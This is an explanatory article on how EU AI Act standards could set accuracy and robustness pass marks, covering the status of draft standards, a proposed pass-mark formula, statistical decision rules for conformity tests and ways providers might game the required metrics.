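Harmonised standards are meant to turn Article 15 into technical specifications. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to cover ten areas, including accuracy and robustness. Once they publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise.

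Suppose doctors complain that a classifier misses too many melanomas in dim photographs. If its maker followed a cited robustness standard, the authority would have to show that the classifier's performance was not "appropriate". Without a cited standard, the maker would have to justify its own pass mark. The standard's content therefore matters a great deal, even though following it is voluntary. In a 2021 analysis of the draft Act, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making.

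### Standards available in December 2026

No harmonised standard for accuracy or robustness exists yet. These are the main documents and their latest recorded status:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Overview of robustness assessment for neural networks | Published 2021, adopted in Europe in December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods | Published 2023 |
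| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical methods | Draft, voting closed in April 2026 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published July 2026, harmonised since October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft out for comment since May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Comment period ended in October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project begun in August 2026, no draft listed then |
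| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun in August 2026, no draft listed then |

The first ISO/IEC document is a technical report, which gives an overview and sets no requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1* (2023) is its European edition. The third document, the draft on statistical tests, was still at the ISO/IEC enquiry stage in June 2026. Even after publication, it would create a legal presumption in the EU only if European bodies adopted it and the Commission cited it.

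CEN first planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in prEN 18229-2, and a comment period on that project closed in January 2026. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards authorities, showed a standard on transparency under the same number. On 4 August CEN began separate projects for accuracy and robustness. Anyone looking for the accuracy standard could still find the wrong document, because in November a German catalogue still listed Part 2 under its old title, with a summary that describes transparency.

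The new projects may miss both deadlines. Part 2 took about 16 months to go from registration to a public draft, and CEN expects to publish the logging standard about a year after sending out the draft. At that pace, drafts on accuracy and robustness would appear around the end of 2027 and the final standards around the end of 2028. CEN could move faster by reusing text from the abandoned joint project. If standards are late, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications".

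The exception is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as the first standard to support the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists it as a harmonised standard from 14 October 2026. It specifies how a provider should set up and maintain its quality management. A provider that follows it is presumed to meet the Act's requirements for quality management, but this presumption does not cover the accuracy of the provider's products.

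In the United States, NIST has concentrated on how to run and report tests. In January 2026 it published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on how to choose automated benchmarks for language models, run them and report the results. The draft sets no general pass mark. A second NIST report from early 2026, AI 800-3, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. Anyone setting a pass mark needs to make the same distinction, because a system can meet the mark on the test questions without meeting it on the wider range.

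### A threshold without a number

The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires a pass mark. Testers must set this threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the domain, the particular use, existing knowledge and good practice, and must justify their choice in writing. A system counts as robust if its measured drop in performance, or measured share of failed tests, is lower than the threshold. The draft does not recommend a value.

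That is understandable in a document that covers everything from speech recognition to heart monitors. A fixed threshold still prevents the most obvious abuse, which is choosing the pass mark after seeing the result. But the draft leaves some room for this, because a provider that sets no threshold at the start of a project has to set one during development, based on a baseline performance evaluation. A provider could find that accuracy falls by 6 points in dim light and then set the limit at 7. To prevent this, the provider would need to explain why patients can tolerate a fall of 7 points, and use new images for the final test.

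A limit on how far performance may drop when conditions change does not account for the starting level, so a specification also needs a minimum level of performance under the changed conditions.

The draft calls for a separate check against the relevant threshold in each part of the domain. This helps prevent a good average from hiding a weak spot, but more checks also make it more likely that a good classifier will fail at least one by chance. Suppose a classifier is good enough in all of 20 conditions and has a 95% chance of passing each test. If the results are independent, it has only a 36% chance of passing all 20. Testers can use more images for each condition, or plan in advance how to confirm a single failure. Ignoring one failure in 20 would be risky, since the failed condition might be the one that matters most.

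### A floor and a claimed level

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose a formula for the missing number. Their software automatically checks whether a system meets the AI Act's technical requirements, including whether it resists a high enough share of attacks. The pass mark is

pass mark = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated loss)

The floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. The claimed level is the robustness the provider states in its technical documentation. The tolerated loss is the largest decline from that level that the provider declares acceptable. The software records all three values and their sources so an assessor can challenge them.

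Here is how the formula would treat three providers with a floor of 90% and a tolerated loss of 3 points (made-up figures):

| | Provider A | Provider B | Provider C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed level | 98% | 94% | 91% |
| Claimed level minus tolerated loss | 95% | 91% | 88% |
| Pass mark | 95% | 91% | 90% |
| Measured level | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Result | Fail | Pass | Pass |

All three systems resist the same share of attacks, but provider A's system fails because the provider promised more. The formula combines two questions, whether the system is good enough for its field and whether it is as good as advertised. Provider A's system is good enough but falls short of its documentation, so correcting the documentation might be a better remedy than withdrawing the system. Reporting the two results separately would show this.

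The formula also gives providers a reason to claim less, although those that compete on quality have a commercial reason to claim more. No claim can lower the pass mark below the floor, so the floor is the most important value for safety. It is also the hardest to justify. Paul and Nandy suggest HELM, a broad benchmark of language models, as a possible source. But a HELM score and a success rate against a particular set of attacks measure different things, so the score can't be used directly as the minimum for that rate. A floor based on what current systems achieve could also be too low for a dangerous use or needlessly high for a harmless one.

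Paul and Nandy tried their software on an advisory chatbot and a marketing-text generator. In the chatbot, the software found all eight problems that experts had found, and took 18 hours of work instead of 72. In one test, 8% of 200 attacks got the chatbot to give prohibited advice, which the researchers judged too many. They don't report the floor, claim or tolerance behind this verdict. The chatbot's operator had never tested it against attacks, so it is unclear what claimed level the formula could have used. Agreement with the experts shows that the software finds similar problems, but not that its pass marks are right. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the values currently rest on expert judgement.

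Their software compares the measured rate directly with the pass mark, as the ISO/IEC draft does. A measured rate of 8% over 200 attacks is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 12%, so the result could fall on the wrong side of the pass mark by chance.

### Twenty failures in 500 tests

Suppose a standard requires a failure rate below 5%, and a system fails 20 of 500 independent tests. The observed rate is 4%, so the system passes if that rate is compared directly with the 5% threshold. But the 95% upper confidence limit, calculated in the same way as the rule of three, is 5.8%, so the tester can't rule out, at that level of confidence, that the true rate is above 5%.

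The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which writes the basic guides on measurement, dealt with this problem in its 2012 guide JCGM 106, *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment*. A decision rule specifies how to take uncertainty into account when comparing a result with a limit. For this test, three such rules are:

- Simple acceptance compares the observed rate with the limit. The system passes with up to 24 failures.
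- Guarded acceptance passes the system only if the upper limit of the estimate is below 5%. It allows up to 16 failures.
- Guarded rejection fails the system only if the lower limit of the estimate is above 5%. It allows up to 33 failures.

With 20 failures, the system passes under simple acceptance and guarded rejection but fails under guarded acceptance. The table gives the chance of passing for different true failure rates:

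| True failure rate | Simple acceptance | Guarded acceptance | Guarded rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99% | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| 4% | 85% | 22% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 47% | 3% | 95% |
| 6% | 15% | 0.3% | 75% |
| 7% | 3% | Under 0.1% | 41% |

Metrologists call the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. Guarded acceptance puts most of the risk on the provider. A system with a true failure rate of 4%, which meets the standard, would fail the test 78% of the time. Guarded rejection puts the risk on users, because a system with a 6% failure rate, which doesn't meet the standard, would pass three times out of four. Simple acceptance divides the risk more evenly, with a 15% chance of misjudging each of these two systems.

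These percentages describe how the rules perform over many tests. To find the chance that this particular system exceeds the limit, a tester also needs to know how plausible each failure rate was before the test. If every rate was equally plausible, 20 failures in 500 leave an 18% chance that the true rate is above 5%. A good record for similar systems would lower that figure.

The choice of rule also affects how many tests a provider will want to run. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time and its provider runs only 20 tests. The agent has a 12% chance of passing under simple acceptance and an 87% chance under guarded rejection, so a provider with a poor system benefits from running few tests. Under guarded acceptance, no system can pass with fewer than 59 tests, and a provider with a good system benefits from running more. If it ran 2,000 tests and found 80 failures, the observed rate would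 still be 4%, but the upper limit would be 4.8% and the system would pass. The provider would need about 3,700 tests to give a system with a true failure rate of 4% a 90% chance of passing.

The same test result can lead to opposite legal outcomes, depending on who has the burden of proof. In 500 tests, a provider can't show that the failure rate is below 5% if there are 17 or more failures, and an authority can't show that it is above 5% if there are 33 or fewer. From 17 to 33 failures, neither can prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses. Once a provider has followed a harmonised standard, that burden falls on the authority. But if the standard itself requires guarded acceptance, the provider has to produce strong evidence before it benefits from the presumption.

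Guarded acceptance is easier to justify for the melanoma classifier, because a missed cancer can be fatal and the provider can reduce its own risk by running more tests. That argument is weaker if good test cases are scarce, because a strict rule could then keep a useful classifier for a rare cancer off the market, which would also harm patients. Simple acceptance is probably enough for a shop's trial of a new greeting. A standard that lets the provider set the failure limit could still specify the decision rule and the minimum number of independent cases.

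### General and sector-specific standards

CEN describes its planned accuracy standard as "not specific to any particular sector". General standards let hospitals and banks use the same terms, and makers of widely used systems don't have to follow different rules for each customer. But general standards can't easily set a pass mark, because a failure rate that is tolerable for sorting job applications may not be tolerable for detecting cancer.

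Tamponi and colleagues propose several layers instead. General standards would define principles and terms. Standards for each field would identify its main risks, link those risks to stages in a system's life, and guide the choice of tests. A regularly updated repository would contain these standards, benchmarks, and "sandboxes", in which developers try out systems under supervision. Providers could use the repository to propose new methods and share what they had learned.

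A dermatology standard would help the maker of the skin-cancer classifier. It could require tests across cameras, skin tones and lighting, and could define robustness by missed melanomas instead of overall accuracy. The maker would have fewer arbitrary choices to make, and a clinic could compare the classifier's results with a competitor's.

Such a system would also take a lot of work, and CEN has yet to publish even the general standards. The repository also raises a legal difficulty, because the presumption of conformity applies to standards that the Commission has reviewed and cited. A method that a provider added last week would not have the same legal effect. The repository could hold informal guidance and new test cases, while the slower, cited standards set the requirements. Someone independent would have to review the proposals, because providers have an interest in tests that their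 own systems pass.

EU law already makes some room for specialisation. The 2026 amendment largely moves AI in machinery into the machinery rules, which must include corresponding requirements by August 2028. The standards bodies are also working on methods for particular tasks, including prEN 18281 for computer vision and ISO/IEC 23282 for language processing. These are narrower than a general standard, but they don't replace a standard for a specific field. A program that classifies skin lesions and one that counts cars both perform computer vision, yet their errors have very different consequences.

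### Procedures and numerical limits

A standard can require a sound procedure, such as documenting the risks, choosing suitable metrics and fixing a threshold in advance. It can also require a result, such as finding at least 95% of melanomas in a specified test. Procedural requirements can apply to systems not yet invented, and they let a provider adapt to the conditions in which its system will be used. But a careless provider can also complete the paperwork, and an assessor may find it hard to reject a threshold that comes with a plausible explanation.

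Numerical limits are easier to enforce, and EU law already uses them for some medical tests. Under rules from 2022, HIV screening tests must detect the virus in all of at least 400 samples known to be HIV-1 positive, and must correctly clear at least 99.5% of at least 5,000 blood donors. These limits are meaningful because the rules specify the kinds and numbers of samples as well as the percentages. By the rule of three, detecting the virus in all 400 samples supports a claim that the test misses fewer than about 0.75% of such samples.

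An agreed reference collection of skin lesions would make a similar limit possible for melanomas. Setting one for a customer-service agent would be harder, because nobody has defined a representative set of refund conversations, and tools and policies differ between shops. A numerical limit without an agreed test would make comparisons worse, because each provider could meet the same 95% on questions it chose itself.

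Pass marks also go out of date. One that rules out poor systems in 2026 may be too easy for those on sale in 2028, and changes in cameras or patients may make an old test irrelevant. A standard could fix the sampling and decision rules for several years and let a public authority update the pass marks more often. This would also separate the statistical questions from the decision about how many missed cancers are acceptable, which needs public accountability more than engineering skill.

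A system also has to stay within any limit after the first test. Paul and Nandy report that their chatbot's rate of made-up answers to the same 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1% over six weeks as its operator rebuilt the collection of documents it searches. With a limit of 5%, the chatbot would have passed at the start and failed six weeks later, even though its language model hadn't changed. The ISO/IEC draft would require regular checks against the original thresholds, at intervals that depend on the risk.

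### Optimising for the required metric

Once a product's sale depends on a metric, providers have a strong reason to improve that metric, whether or not the product gets better. Official fuel figures for cars are a well-documented example. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that in 2001 new European cars used about 8% more fuel on the road than in the official test, and that in 2017 they used about 39% more. Manufacturers had learned to exploit the test's procedures. The EU responded with a more realistic laboratory test and, for pollutants, tests on public roads.

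An AI provider can produce a similar gap without cheating. Suppose a standard limits only the share of refund requests that an agent handles wrongly. The provider could meet it by having the agent pass every difficult request to staff, which might be sensible but would leave the shop with most of the work. Also requiring the agent to complete a minimum share of requests would reveal this. Measuring robustness by the share of accuracy an agent keeps creates a similar problem. An agent that falls from 80% to 68% accuracy when customers make typing errors keeps 85% of its accuracy. If the developer lowered its accuracy on clean messages to 72% and the 68% stayed the same, it would keep 94% and look more robust. Requiring a minimum accuracy under both conditions removes that incentive.

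Repeated attempts are harder to detect. A system with a true failure rate of 6% has a 15% chance of passing the 500-case test under simple acceptance. If the provider tests ten equally poor versions on separate samples and submits the best result, it has an 80% chance of at least one pass. Guarded acceptance lowers that 80% to about 3%. A standard could also require providers to register each attempt before running it and to report all the results, so that an assessor can take into account that the submitted result was the best of several.

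Keeping the test cases secret helps too, but the provider still needs to know what the test covers and be able to challenge a faulty answer key. One solution is to publish the method, the limit and some sample cases, and have an independent laboratory hold the rest.

Benchmarks may also not match the categories in the law. In a 2025 analysis of Article 15, Henrik Nolte, Miriam Rateike and Michèle Finck point out that the Act deals with deliberate attacks under cybersecurity and with unintended disturbances under robustness, whereas machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both. A single score that mixes random typos with deliberate attacks could therefore hide a failure to meet one of the two requirements. The ISO/IEC draft puts both under robustness, so anyone using it to show compliance with the Act should report results for the two separately.

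Researchers at the Commission's own Joint Research Centre reviewed about 100 studies in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) and warned against relying heavily on benchmark scores in regulation. Their concerns include leaked test questions, results that providers can game, and benchmarks that don't measure what their names suggest. These problems are reasons to choose a required test carefully, but without one, regulators have to depend on tests that providers choose.

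Tamponi and colleagues note that copyright restricts access to standards, which leads researchers to use other definitions. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a November request for more openness about how the standards bodies work. Patients should be able to find out how many missed melanomas the standard allows and who chose that number, though they don't need to see the secret photographs used to test the classifier.
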